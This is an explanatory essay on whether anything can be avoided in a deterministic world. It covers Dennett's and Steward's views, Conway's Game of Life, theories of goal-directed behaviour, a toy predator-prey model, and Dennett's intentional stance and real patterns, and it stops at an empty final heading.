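# Can anything be avoided in a deterministic world? Dennett's intentional stance and the argument from avoidance

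## Determinism and the puzzle about avoiding things

A hare sees a fox, swerves, and gets away. Most people would say that the hare avoided capture, and that it ran in order to do so. Avoiding something seems to mean preventing a thing that was going to happen. But suppose that the state of the world at dawn, together with the laws of nature, had already fixed everything that would happen that day, including the swerve. Then the hare was never going to be captured, and it is hard to say what it prevented.

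Some philosophers conclude that nothing in such a world avoids anything, and some even deny that the hare would be an agent with a goal. Daniel Dennett (1942–2024), an American philosopher who spent most of his career at Tufts University, disagreed. In *Freedom Evolves* (2003), he argued that deterministic worlds can contain real avoiders, and that determinism therefore does not make everything inevitable. Helen Steward, a British philosopher at the University of Leeds, rejects that argument and holds that action, whether a hare's or a person's, is possible only if the future is still open.

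### Determinism, fatalism and predictability

Dennett borrowed his definition from Peter van Inwagen, the American philosopher whose *An Essay on Free Will* (1983) shaped much of the current debate. Determinism is the thesis that "there is at any instant exactly one physically possible future". A future is physically possible at an instant if it fits both the complete state of the world at that instant and the laws of nature. So if determinism is true, every future that is physically possible when the hare sees the fox contains the same swerve at the same angle. If determinism is false, at least one moment has two or more physically possible futures, though they might differ only in when one atom decays.

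The state that fixes the future has to be the state of everything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* gives the example of a woman who stays outdoors a little longer because a bright blue star has caught her eye. A month earlier, the starlight was still outside the solar system, so no description of the solar system alone at that time fixes what she does.

Steward (2006), in *Determinism and Inevitability*, uses Dennett's definition of determinism throughout and warns that some of her conclusions may not carry over to other definitions. Dennett's version concerns only the future. The standard alternative, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* (2003), is stronger in that it also covers the past. On that version, a complete description of the world at any one time, together with the laws of nature, entails a complete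 description of it at every other time.

Fatalism is the different thesis that an outcome will happen whatever anyone does. Dennett, interviewed for Reason's *Pulling Our Own Strings*, called it "determinism with you left out." Fatalists have traditionally appealed to the will or foreknowledge of the gods, whereas determinism appeals only to earlier states of the world and the laws of nature. If the hare is fated to survive, it survives whether it runs or sits still. In a deterministic world, however, the hare survives because it runs, and the fox would have caught it if it had sat still.

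Holbach, the eighteenth-century materialist, showed the same confusion when he compared a human being to a swimmer whom the current carries along whether he consents or not, which makes all effort look pointless. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on incompatibilism, philosophers on both sides of the free will debate now regard that as a mistake. Even if our choices have earlier causes, as determinism implies, they are still causes themselves. If a person raises her hand because she chose to, then, other things being equal, she would not have raised it without that choice. This removes one bad reason for doubting that the hare avoided anything, but the puzzle remains, because under determinism running was the only thing the hare could have done next.

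Determinism also does not imply that anyone could predict the chase, so a fox's failure to guess which way the hare will turn does not show whether the world is deterministic. People have associated determinism with predictability since the early nineteenth century, when Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force and every position at one instant and could work out the whole future. Nothing inside a world like ours could do this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on causal determinism gives the example of a frictionless billiard table with a rounded obstacle on it. Newton's laws fix the ball's path completely, but each bounce off the obstacle magnifies any small difference in its starting direction, so long-range forecasts soon fail. A world could also be predictable without being deterministic, since chance events on a very small scale can average out on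 a larger one.

Compatibilism about some power, usually free will, is the view that the power can exist in a deterministic world, and incompatibilism is the view that it cannot. Both views leave open whether determinism is true. An incompatibilist should also hold that the power could exist in some nondeterministic world, because if it is impossible in every world, determinism does not explain its absence. The same terms apply to agency and to the power to avoid things, so someone could be a compatibilist about hares avoiding foxes and an incompatibilist about human free will.

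### Whether our own world is deterministic

Nobody knows. Determinism needs laws that hold everywhere without exception, and some philosophers of science, Nancy Cartwright among them, doubt that there are any. Even Newtonian mechanics, the theory that inspired Laplace, has gaps. John Norton described a ball at rest on top of a specially shaped frictionless dome which, as far as Newton's equations go, may stay there for ever or may start to slide at any moment and in any direction. (Critics question whether the dome is a proper Newtonian system.)

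Quantum mechanics, the usual reason for saying that determinism is false, is a weaker reason than its reputation suggests. The theory's central equation, the Schrödinger equation, is normally read as deterministic. Chance enters through a further postulate, that a measurement makes the quantum state "collapse" at random into one of several outcomes. The many-worlds interpretation has no collapse. David Bohm's 1952 theory gives every particle a definite position and a deterministic law of motion. It matches the predictions of ordinary quantum mechanics, though nobody has yet extended it to cover all of modern particle physics.

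Physicists have not agreed on any of these. *Nature* surveyed more than 1,100 researchers, most of them physicists, and Scientific American reported the results in July 2025 in *Physicists Can’t Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality*. Of the respondents, 36% favoured the Copenhagen interpretation, which has long been the textbook view and usually includes random collapse. Another 15% favoured many worlds, and 7% favoured Bohm's theory. Only 24% thought their favourite was correct; the others considered it adequate, or useful in some circumstances.

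The dispute about avoidance does not depend on whether our world is deterministic, because it concerns whether hares would avoid foxes if the world were deterministic. It needs an example of a world in which determinism is beyond doubt.

### Conway's Game of Life

Dennett took his example from the game "life", devised by the British mathematician John Horton Conway. Martin Gardner (1970) introduced it in *Scientific American*, in *The fantastic combinations of John Conway's new solitaire game "life"*, as a pastime for a large checkerboard and a supply of counters. Someone lays out a starting pattern, and the rule then determines every later pattern without any further moves by a player.

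The board is an endless grid of square cells, each of them live or dead at any moment. Every cell has eight neighbours, counting diagonals. To get from one moment to the next, count the live neighbours of each cell:

- If a cell has exactly three, it is live at the next moment, whatever it was before.
- If it has exactly two, it stays as it is.
- With any other number, it is dead at the next moment.

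All the cells change at once. That is the entire physics of this world.

The example below starts with three live cells in a row on an otherwise empty grid. A # marks a live cell and a dot marks a dead one. The middle block shows how many live neighbours each cell has.

```
now            live neighbours    next
. . . . .      1 2 3 2 1          . . # . .
. # # # .      1 1 2 1 1          . . # . .
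. . . . .      1 2 3 2 1          . . # . .
```

The centre cell has two live neighbours, so it stays live. The cells at either end of the row have only one each, so they die. The two dead cells directly above and below the centre have three each, so they come alive. The four dead cells diagonal to the centre have two each and stay dead. The row is now a column. The next move turns it back into a row, and the pattern, which Conway called the blinker, keeps alternating until something runs into it.

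Life fits Dennett's definition, provided that nobody changes cells by hand, because the rule assigns exactly one next grid to every grid. It does not fit the definition that requires each state to determine both the past and the future. A two-by-two block of live cells stays as it is, and an L of three live cells turns into the same block in one move, so you can't work out the past of a grid that contains a block from the grid alone.

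Life is hard to predict even though it is deterministic. Conway experimented for a long time to find a rule that would make populations behave unpredictably. When Gardner wrote, Conway had followed one five-cell pattern, the R-pentomino, for 460 moves without finding out how it would end. It settles down after 1,103 moves. Mathematicians have since shown that no general procedure can determine, for every pair of patterns, whether the first will ever produce the second.

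Some patterns travel. The best known is the glider, which has five live cells:

```
start      move 1     move 2     move 3     move 4
. # . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
. . # .    # . # .    . . # .    . # . .    . . # .
# # # .    . # # .    # . # .    . . # #    . . . #
. . . .    . # . .    . # # .    . # # .    . # # #
```

After four moves the original shape is back, one cell lower and one cell to the right. The shape travels even though the cells stay in place and only switch on and off. Its speed is a quarter of the highest speed at which anything can spread across the grid.

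Other patterns destroy gliders. The commonest of these "eaters" has seven live cells:

```
# # . .
# . # .
. . # .
. . # #
```

Left alone, the eater never changes, because each live cell has two or three live neighbours and no dead cell has exactly three. When a glider hits it at the right angle, cells between the two shapes come alive and form a bridge. The bridge then dies of overcrowding, taking part of each shape with it. The rest of the glider dies away, while the eater is whole again four moves after the collision. Bill Gosper discovered the reaction late in 1971. According to LifeWiki's *Eater 1*, the eater is the smallest glider eater and the quickest to recover. It can also destroy blinkers and several larger patterns.

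People who design large Life patterns ("Life hackers", in Dennett's phrase) think in terms of gliders and eaters, and rarely in terms of single cells. They do this because a grid of a million cells by a million has 2 to the trillionth power possible starting states, far too many to search by trial and error. They also want their constructions to last, so they favour parts that can absorb, deflect or dodge whatever comes at them, or repair themselves afterwards. This leads to Dennett's claim that Life contains avoiders. His invented critic Conrad objects that real avoidance changes something that was going to happen.

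Life is a useful test case because it has no undiscovered laws or quantum events, so anyone who finds avoidance there cannot be relying on a gap in the physics. But an eater is a poor comparison for a hare. It does not detect the glider or get out of the way; it has a shape that the rule happens to restore. Someone who refuses to call this avoidance may be reacting to the eater's simplicity rather than to determinism. People have built working computers and self-copying patterns in Life, so in principle a pattern could detect an approaching glider and move in response. Anyone who denied that such a pattern could avoid the glider because Life is deterministic would have to defend that objection without relying on the simplicity of eaters.

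### Three questions about the hare

It is easy to answer one question about the hare and believe that one has answered another.

Behaviour is goal-directed when it varies with circumstances in ways that tend to bring about one kind of outcome. A hare fleeing a fox breaks left when the fox comes from the right, and right when the fox comes from the left, and either way it tends to stay out of reach. Goal-directed behaviour does not have to succeed. A hare that dodges twice and is then caught and killed was behaving in a goal-directed way throughout, even though it did not avoid capture.

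The hare avoided an outcome only if that outcome failed to happen because of what the hare did. If a farmer shoots the fox while the hare is asleep, the hare survives but hasn't avoided anything. Conrad's objection applies here, because if only one future was possible, it is unclear in what sense capture was ever a prospect.

Even if the hare avoided capture by running, perhaps nothing was avoidable in a sense that matters. With the world exactly as it was, the fox may have been unable to catch the hare, and the hare unable to do anything but run. Steward suggests that people who fear determinism care mostly about what they could and could not have done in the actual situation, and that learning what would have been possible under slightly different conditions is little comfort to them.

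Someone could consistently answer yes to the first two questions and no to the last. The hare would then have a goal and escape by its own efforts, in a world where everything that happens had to happen. Dennett wanted a yes to all three. Steward ends her 2006 paper by offering a choice about Life. We can call what goes on there avoidance and give up the idea that whatever is avoidable could have come about, or we can keep that idea and deny that anything in Life avoids anything. She regards the choice as largely a matter of terminology.

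## When behaviour is directed at a goal

The obvious reason to say the hare has a goal is that it wants to live and believes running will help. But biologists also describe growing tadpoles and swimming bacteria as directed at goals, and engineers say the same of torpedoes, though few people think any of these wants or believes anything. Since the 1940s, scientists and philosophers have therefore tried to define goal-directed behaviour without mentioning minds.

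Three cases help to test definitions of goal-directed behaviour. People disagree about whether a thermostat, which keeps a room near a chosen temperature, has a goal. Nearly everyone thinks that a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl has none. A fox that chases a hare and loses it clearly had a goal, so no definition can require that the goal be reached.

### Feedback

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, based their definition of goal-directed behaviour on negative feedback, in which a system registers how far it is from some final condition and uses the difference to correct itself. The paper grew out of war work. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Wiener and Bigelow had been trying to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. A target-seeking torpedo works by negative feedback, while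 a clock does not, because it isn't heading for any final condition. The three called behaviour like the torpedo's "teleological", the traditional term for things explained by their ends, and pointed out that teleology in this sense is compatible with determinism. The torpedo's corrections can follow from the laws of nature as strictly as the clock's ticks do.

The thermostat easily counts as goal-directed, since it responds to the gap between the room's temperature and the setting. The ball is harder to classify, because gravity brings it back whichever way someone pushes it, which looks rather like error correction. Rosenblueth and colleagues could exclude the ball because they recognised purpose only in "active" behaviour, where the object supplies the energy, and the ball's energy comes from whoever lifted it up the side. But they also classed a bird's soaring flight as passive, so their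 criterion would exclude a vulture soaring towards a carcass, which clearly has a goal.

Feedback can readily explain ordinary failures to reach a goal. The 1943 paper describes a machine that steers towards a moving light, overshoots, corrects too hard and swings more and more widely until it misses. People with damage to the cerebellum do much the same when they lift a glass of water to their lips. A fox chasing a hare also corrects its errors, turning whenever the hare turns, until it gives up. Failures are harder to explain when the goal no longer exists. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, mentions a salmon whose native stream has dried up. The salmon is still trying to get home, but it can't receive any signals from the stream.

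### Persistence and plasticity

Gerd Sommerhoff, in 1950, and the American philosopher Ernest Nagel, in 1961 and 1977, looked at the overall pattern of behaviour. Bedau sets out Nagel's version in *Goal-directed systems and the good*. Behaviour is plastic with respect to some state if the system can reach that state by different paths or from different starting points. It is persistent if the system can, within limits, adjust to whatever threatens to keep it from that state. The standard example is the water in a mammal's blood. If the animal drinks or sweats, its kidneys adjust how fast they remove water from the blood and its muscles adjust how fast they release water into it, so the blood stays close to 90% water.

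A thermostat that controls both heating and cooling is plastic and persistent, and so is the fox. The phrase "within limits" allows for the fox failing to catch a hare that is too fast. But the ball also meets both conditions, since it reaches the bottom from anywhere in the bowl and returns there after a push. Nagel saw that if these conditions were enough, nearly everything that settles into an equilibrium would have a goal, and calling something goal-directed would tell us almost nothing about it.

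He therefore added the condition that, in a goal-directed system, only the arrangement of the parts, not the laws of nature alone, may link the disturbances to the corrections. His example was the Watt governor, a pair of spinning arms that regulates the speed of a steam engine. When the governor is disconnected from the engine, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms. In the bowl, by contrast, the laws of motion seem to link the push and the return directly.

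Bedau answered that they do so only while the bowl is in one piece. If the bowl is smashed, the ball no longer comes back, so the bowl's shape plays the same part as the linkage between governor and engine. He tried six versions of the condition and rejected them all. One required two independent restoring forces, but a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath has two, and nobody would say that adding the magnet gave it a goal.

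Bedau suggested that the ball's behaviour isn't goal-directed because it has no value for anything. If an animal kept its balance using a ball in a bowl inside its head, the ball would be part of a goal-directed system, even though it would roll exactly as before. This suggestion explains the ball's case better than Nagel's condition does. But a failed hunt doesn't benefit the fox, so to classify it as goal-directed, Bedau would have to count the benefit that success would have brought.

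### Doing whatever leads to the goal

In a 1964 book, the philosopher Charles Taylor related a creature's behaviour to what its situation requires. Bennett (1983), in *Cognitive ethology*, stated the idea more compactly. Let G be an outcome, such as a fox catching a hare, and let A be an action, such as turning left. The fox is A/G at some moment if its build and situation ensure that, if it turns left soon, it will catch the hare shortly afterwards. As a first attempt at a definition, the fox has G as its goal if it reliably does whatever would lead to G, as long as it is physically able to. For example, it turns left or digs, depending on which would lead to catching the hare.

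Bennett pointed out that no animal is like this. He could decide to feed a fox if and only if it lay down and stood up three times in quick succession. The fox wouldn't do this to get food, because it would have no information about the arrangement. So he revised the definition to say that an animal has G as a goal if it does an action whenever it "registers" that the action would lead to G. Registering is supposed to be weaker than believing, so that simple creatures can do it too.

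This fits a hopeless hunt badly, because if the hare is too fast, nothing the fox can do would lead to a catch, and so there is no such fact for the fox to register. Bennett gives a looser version in *Folk-Psychological Explanations* that avoids this problem. In his version, the animal gets sensory evidence that a movement will lead to G, and it makes that movement. Since evidence can mislead, this allows for a fox that chases a hare it has no chance of catching or pounces on a rustle made by the wind, and for the salmon that follows good evidence to a stream that no longer exists.

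Bennett held that a system has a goal only if the goal unites a range of behaviour that no single mechanical generalisation covers. This excludes a thermostat set to 68 degrees, because everything it does is covered by the rule that its switch closes whenever the temperature falls to 66 and opens whenever it rises to 70. The ball is presumably excluded too, since one simple law covers all its movements in the bowl. An animal qualifies if it gets its food by running, digging, climbing or keeping still, depending on what it sees, smells and hears. There are many cases in between. Christopher Peacocke objected that a creature with only one way of catching flies would then have no goal in catching them. Bennett accepted this for a creature that also responded to only one kind of stimulus.

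Bennett recommended varying the conditions to find out which sort of creature one is dealing with. Suppose an animal always makes a certain movement when it detects a certain smell. The smell usually comes from leopards, and the movement usually gets the animal away from them. The animal may be escaping from leopards or only reacting to the smell. To find out, one can give it other signs of a leopard, or put it where only a different movement would get it away, and see what it does.

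### A predator and two kinds of prey

The same method works in a toy world that we know is deterministic. The world is a line of numbered cells, with a predator at 0, a prey at 6 and the prey's burrow at 10. At each tick, the predator moves one cell towards the prey. If the predator is then within three cells of the prey, the prey moves two cells towards the burrow. Otherwise the prey stays where it is. The predator catches the prey if they land on the same cell.

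| Tick | Predator moves to | Distance to prey | Prey ends the tick at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 10 (safe) |

Every line of the table would be the same if the prey were clockwork, unable to detect the predator and always moving two cells at tick 3 and two more at tick 5. Someone who saw only this chase could not tell the two kinds of prey apart.

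Start the predator at 4, though, and they come apart at once. At tick 1 the predator moves to 5, and the sensing prey, now only one cell away, moves to 8. At tick 2 the predator moves to 6 and the prey reaches its burrow. The clockwork prey is still sitting at 6 when the predator gets there. Other starting points give these results:

| Predator starts at | Sensing prey | Clockwork prey |
|---|---|---|
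| 0 | safe at tick 5 | safe at tick 5 |
| 1 | safe at tick 4 | safe at tick 5 |
| 2 | safe at tick 3 | safe at tick 5 |
| 3 | safe at tick 2 | caught at tick 3 |
| 4 | safe at tick 2 | caught at tick 2 |
| 5 | caught at tick 1 | caught at tick 1 |

The clockwork prey survives three of the six starts, but only because its fixed timetable happens to be fast enough. The sensing prey moves sooner when the predator starts closer. It also recovers from accidents. If each prey in the original chase is pushed back one cell, from 8 to 7, just after tick 3, the sensing prey moves again at ticks 4 and 6 and reaches the burrow one tick late. The clockwork prey makes its last move at tick 5 and stops at 9, one cell short of the burrow, where the predator catches it at tick 9.

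So the sensing prey's goal-directedness shows in how its behaviour varies from one starting position to another. Each row of the table shows one start, and determinism allows each prey only one future in each row, but it doesn't limit how much the rows can differ. The fact that the sensing prey could do only one thing when the predator started at 0 doesn't show that it lacks a goal, because the relevant variation is between rows.

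The two prey already differ in the first row, even if the predator does start at 0 and no other chase ever takes place. They move identically in that row, but one contains something that responds to the predator's distance, and the other contains a timer. Trying other starts is a way of finding out which of these a prey contains.

By Bennett's standard even the sensing prey has no goal, because one short rule covers everything it does, and the rule is easy to defeat. Suppose the predator starts at 9, between the prey and the burrow. When it moves to 8, it is within three cells of the prey, so the prey runs two cells towards the burrow and lands on the predator. A hare does better, since it runs left or right depending on where the fox is. It is reasonable to require much more flexibility than the sensing prey has before speaking of a goal. But this flexibility is a richer pattern of behaviour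 across different situations, and it doesn't require that the same situation could lead to two different futures.

### Freedom without indeterminism

Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Resolving teleology's false dilemma*, conclude that teleology requires freedom but deny that freedom requires indeterminism. They start from the intuition that there is no point in talking about aims unless the outcome is in doubt, which seems to count against determinism. A lion may fail to catch a gazelle, so we say that it tries to. We also say that an acorn aims at becoming an oak, although a squirrel will probably eat it.

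Babcock and McShea explain goal-directed behaviour by what they call fields. A field is a large physical structure that directs smaller things inside it, as a chemical gradient in a pond directs a bacterium towards food. Because the field surrounds the bacterium, it can guide the bacterium from any starting point and put it back on course after a knock. This explains plasticity and persistence, which Babcock and McShea regard as signs of goal-directedness and not as its definition. Freedom, in their account, is movement that does not depend on the field. A grain of sand may knock the bacterium off course, or a second field may interfere, as when wind blows a beach ball against the current. The movement may also come from inside, as when a bacterium swimming in a straight line tumbles into a new direction unrelated to the gradient. Both the field's guidance and this freedom could exist in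 a deterministic world.

Their simplest illustration is a helium balloon drifting around a room. Even if strict laws fix every collision between the atoms inside and every movement of the balloon, the atoms are free with respect to the balloon. They have to go where it goes, but inside it they move about independently of its drifting.

This is a real sense of "free", but a limited one. With everything exactly as it was, no atom could have gone anywhere else. Babcock and McShea at one point describe freedom as the capacity for some outcomes to have been otherwise, which suggests a stronger sense than the balloon example supports. They expect opponents of compatibilism to complain that they have redefined the word. But they don't need anything stronger to explain goals. Acorns have different fates because they fall in different places and meet different squirrels. This variation is between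 acorns, like the variation between the rows of the table, and it doesn't require any single acorn to have two possible futures.

They also describe a self-driving car that is similar to the clockwork prey and has no sensors or satellite guidance. Its makers have programmed every turn of the wheel in advance, for journeys from any of a thousand starting points to any of a thousand destinations. If it starts anywhere else, or a pothole throws it to one side, it never arrives. Babcock and McShea say this car isn't teleological, because nothing guides it while it is moving. A longer list of routes would make the failures rarer but still wouldn't guide the car. Determinism isn't the problem, since an ordinary self-driving car may be just as deterministic. They admit that a car could conceivably behave teleologically without any field to guide it, but think it practically impossible to build one.

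The usual objection to their theory is that it counts too many things as goal-directed. A ball in a funnel moves within a gravitational field, reaches the bottom from anywhere and recovers when a bump in the surface deflects it, so they count it as teleological to some degree. They exclude a ball in a tight-fitting tube because it has no room to deviate. They accept that calling the ball in the funnel teleological sounds strange, but reply that freedom comes in degrees and that the ball has almost none of the kind that comes from inside. This separates the ball from the hare, but it means that internally generated freedom makes most of the distinctions people expect the word "goal" to mark, and Nagel's worry about a label that fits almost everything still applies to the rest of the theory.

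### Ernst Mayr's programs

The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr drew a distinction that deals with the funnel. In "teleomatic" processes, the laws of nature alone bring about an end state, while in "teleonomic" ones a built-in program guides the process. A falling rock and a piece of cooling iron are teleomatic. A salmon's journey home is teleonomic, and its program is partly in its DNA and partly learned. In *The Idea of Teleology*, Mayr (1992) warned against confusing a goal with an endpoint, since a rainstorm also ends but has no goal. On this view the ball has only an endpoint, while the fox has a goal even when the hunt fails, because a program was guiding it.

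Babcock and McShea suspect that Mayr was trying to dodge determinism. As they read him, he thought teleology needs a little chance in the world, and he used the word "mechanistic", which he never explained, to sound loyal to physics while leaving room for that chance. They reply that teleology doesn't need it. They are right, but their account of his motive is a guess, and Mayr's 1992 article suggests a different one. There he brings in programs to answer the objection that a future goal cannot direct present events. A program can direct them because it exists before the behaviour starts, whether or not the future is open.

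They also disagree about where the guidance comes from. Mayr places it inside the organism, while Babcock and McShea place it outside, because nothing inside a bacterium specifies where the food is. Each side seems to have half of the explanation. The bacterium needs the gradient to give it a direction, but it also needs something inside it that responds to the gradient, which a grain of sand lacks.

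The program view also has problems. Suppes (2012), in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, recalls Nagel's example of the knee-jerk reflex, which is as much the product of a program as anything in the body but lacks the persistence of goal-directed behaviour. Okasha adds that genes respond constantly to their surroundings, so the idea that a fixed set of instructions controls an animal's behaviour is at best a metaphor.

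### Whether goals are really there

Okasha asks whether statements about goals in biology are literally true, or whether we project goals onto nature, either by mistake or because it is a useful way to think. His answer depends on how biologists use the word "goal".

He is most doubtful about the broad use, which covers tadpoles turning into frogs, bodies regulating their temperature, migrating birds and steam engines. Biologists rarely call all of these "goal-directed". We learn nothing about how a salmon finds its stream by studying how a salamander regrows a leg, so the class may not be a natural kind, a grouping that reflects a real division in nature. Psychologists have also found that people tend from an early age to see purposes where there are none. Perhaps these processes share only that they strike us as things someone would do on purpose. Nagel had a similar worry in 1961. In a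 passage that Suppes quotes, Nagel noted that people once regarded even falling bodies as goal-directed, and he left open whether the distinction always has an objective basis.

Okasha is more confident about individual animals. Here "goal-directed" means that the behaviour comes from an inner representation of the goal, and he thinks this is probably true of some species. The psychologist Anthony Dickinson proposed a test for this kind of behaviour. An experimenter trains a rat to press a lever for a reward, then conditions it to dislike the reward. A rat with a goal should stop pressing, while a rat that continues is acting from habit. Like Bennett's test, this involves changing the conditions and observing how the behaviour changes.

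However, behaviour that looks planned can result from a simple rule. *Portia* spiders take long detours to reach their prey, even losing sight of it on the way, and seem to plan the route beforehand. Experiments have shown that they follow a simple rule about horizontal lines in their field of view.

Evolutionary biologists also write as if organisms had goals. They say, for instance, that worker honeybees eat other workers' eggs because they want the queen's offspring to be reared instead. Okasha does not think the bees want anything, but he defends this way of talking because most of an organism's traits evolved to serve one overall end, its survival and reproduction, and treating the organism as a single agent captures that. This way of talking no longer works when the traits serve conflicting ends. An ant infected with a liver fluke climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself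 to the tip, where a sheep may eat it. This helps the parasite, which needs to get into a sheep, but not the ant.

None of Okasha's reasons for doubt involves determinism, so they would all be just as strong if the future were open. They don't cast doubt on the facts in the table either. The sensing prey escapes when the predator starts at 4, whether or not tadpoles and steam engines belong in the same category. To defend the broad use, Okasha proposes that goal-directed systems contain an inner state, not necessarily conscious, that represents the goal and helps to bring it about. The sensing prey probably has no such state, since it responds only to distance. A hare may well have one, and because it would be a physical state of the hare's brain, it could exist in a deterministic world as easily as in any other.

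## Dennett's intentional stance

Okasha's defence of goals relies on a state inside the animal. Dennett started instead by asking what an observer has to assume about a system to predict its behaviour. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) described three ways of making predictions, which he called stances, and illustrated them with a chess-playing computer.

### One chess program, three stances

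Suppose you are playing against a chess program. It could take your knight, but it would lose a rook a few moves later. Will it take the knight?

From the physical stance, you would predict the machine's reply by examining the state of its circuits and using the laws of nature to trace the electrical effects of your move. This would work in principle, but no one could keep track of so many variables. People mostly use the physical stance for breakdowns, such as predicting that a computer won't respond because it isn't plugged in.

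From the design stance, you ignore what the machine is made of and assume it works as its makers intended. If you had the program, you could follow its instructions step by step to find its next move. Even in 1971, the best chess programs were too complex for their designers to predict in this way.

From the intentional stance, you treat the program as a rational player. You assume it wants to win, knows where the pieces are, and can see that taking the knight would lose it a rook, so you predict it will leave the knight alone. This prediction requires some knowledge of chess but none of circuits or code. It can fail even if nothing breaks, because the program may play badly.

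The same person can take all three stances toward a chess computer, using the intentional stance when playing against it, the design stance when improving its program and the physical stance when repairing it. Dennett added that the intentional stance works on chess computers whether or not they are conscious, and whether or not they operate deterministically.

### How the intentional strategy works

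Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, set out the procedure:

1. Decide to treat the system as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its situation and purpose. As a rule, credit it with the truths that matter to its interests and that its experience has put within its reach.
3. Work out what it ought to want. For people, the basic list includes survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain.
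4. Predict that it will do whatever would further those desires if its beliefs were true.

The hare has seen the fox, so it believes there is a fox in front of it. It also wants to stay alive, so we predict that it will run. If a second fox is hiding behind the hedge, the hare has had no chance to find out, so we also predict that it may run straight towards the hedge. The strategy can therefore predict mistakes as well as successes.

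Predictions from the intentional stance are usually rough. They don't give the angle of the hare's swerve, and in chess they typically leave several moves open. But because they ignore the details, they still hold when the details change.

Dennett then made the stronger claim that a system that is "reliably and voluminously predictable" in this way really is a believer, and that there is nothing more to being one. The predictions must be voluminous because almost anything fits some story about beliefs and desires. A lectern behaves just as it would if it believed it was at the centre of the civilised world and wanted to stay there. Dennett excluded the lectern because we learn nothing new from this story, since we already knew that the lectern would stay put and chose its beliefs and desires to match.

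### The Martian physicists

That answer seems to make belief depend on the observer's ignorance. Robert Nozick suggested imagining Martians who understand us as thoroughly as engineers understand thermostats. They can predict the closing Dow Jones average days ahead by calculating the movement of every particle on Wall Street. Since they can do this without supposing that anyone wants or believes anything, there may be no believers on Earth from their point of view.

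Dennett replied that the Martians would be missing something objective. They predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords when he telephones an order for 500 shares of General Motors. But he could have dialled differently or used other words, or a colleague could have placed the order, and the market would have carried on in much the same way. Martians who don't realise this have missed a real pattern, even though all their predictions are correct.

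Dennett also imagined a prediction contest between a Martian and a human. They watch Mrs Gardner answer the telephone. She repeats that the caller will be home within the hour with his boss, and asks him to pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle in it. The Martian predicts the same, but only after calculating a vast number of physical events, including the car slowing down at a junction five miles away, where it would otherwise have hit another vehicle. The human knows nothing about the junction, so the human's success looks like magic to the Martian.

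If determinism is true, this morning's physical state and the laws of nature fix the whole journey, including the braking. The Martians need nothing else to predict it. But the human relies on a fact about more than that one journey. If the other vehicle had come from the left, or the first shop had been shut, the driver would probably still have come home with wine. These are counterfactuals, statements about what would have happened if something had been different, and they can be true in a deterministic world. They compare different starting points, as the rows of the predator table did in the last section.

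Dennett opened the essay with W. Somerset Maugham's story of a servant who meets Death in Baghdad and flees to Samarra, where Death was expecting to meet him that night. Fatalists believe that such outcomes happen whatever people do. Dennett thought them wrong but "almost right", because some patterns in human affairs do persist through many disturbances. But the driver gets home despite the other vehicle because he brakes, and he would have crashed if he had ignored it.

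A Martian could answer Dennett by calculating what would have happened from thousands of slightly different starting states and comparing the results. It would see that many different movements lead to the same purchase. But it would then have found the pattern, which supports Dennett's claim that the pattern exists.

### When a pattern is real

*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) gives a test for whether a pattern is real. Dennett used six pictures, A to F, each made of ten rows of ninety dots. A computer program printed every row in alternating runs of ten black and ten white dots, starting with black, which produced five black bars. It added random errors, more in some pictures than in others. Dennett called the underlying pattern "bar code".

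One can always transmit a picture by giving the colour of every dot, which takes 900 bits at one bit per dot. Stating the bar-code rule and then identifying the dots that break it may be shorter. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. He took the idea from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who defined a series as random if nothing much shorter than the series can specify it.

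Bedau and Humphreys (2008), who reprinted the essay in *Emergence*, give the noise levels in the table below. Picture D has about nine wrong dots. Giving the position of one dot among 900 takes ten bits, so listing these nine takes about 90. Picture B has about 90 wrong dots, and listing them the same way would take 900 bits, which saves nothing.

The pattern in B still passes the test, because there are more efficient codes than a plain list. If a proportion p of the dots are wrong, the fewest bits that can identify them, on average, is 900 × H(p), where

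H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

| Picture | Wrong dots | Bits needed to identify them |
|---|---|---|
| D | 1% | about 70 |
| B | 10% | about 420 |
| A and C | 25% | about 730 |
| E | 33% | about 820 |
| F | 50% | 900 |

Stating the rule takes a few dozen more bits. Bar code is therefore real in the first five pictures, though only just in E. It is gone in F, because half the dots are wrong and the rule predicts a dot's colour no better than a coin toss. Dennett knew that the same program had printed F, but he was reluctant to say that F contained a pattern nobody could ever detect.

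Ordinary image files behave similarly. The philosopher Tyler Millhouse compressed six 65 KB images of a checkerboard, each noisier than the last. According to results republished by Geometry Matters, the cleanest image shrank to 1 KB and the noisiest did not shrink.

Dennett then returned to Conway's Game of Life. Because one simple rule determines each cell's next state and no cell is hidden, predictions from the physical stance are perfect. But a large enough pattern can work as a computer that plays chess. William Poundstone estimated that a self-copying pattern containing a general-purpose computer would need about ten trillion cells.

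Suppose such a pattern is playing chess against itself. We could predict its next move by calculating the states of trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. Someone who knows which streams of gliders stand for which moves could instead find White's best move and predict that the program will play it. This second method is riskier, since the program may be a poor player or stray debris may wreck the machine. But it saves an enormous amount of work, even in a world whose physics is completely known.

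The compression test shows that there is a pattern, but not that the pattern involves a goal. Newton's laws give a very short description of a ball rolling in a bowl, and saying that the ball wants to reach the bottom doesn't make it any shorter. A description of the chess player, however, becomes much shorter when it mentions what the player is trying to achieve. So Dennett needs to require both that there is a pattern and that a description in terms of beliefs and desires captures it better than the alternatives do.

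### Thermostats, vending machines and lookup tables

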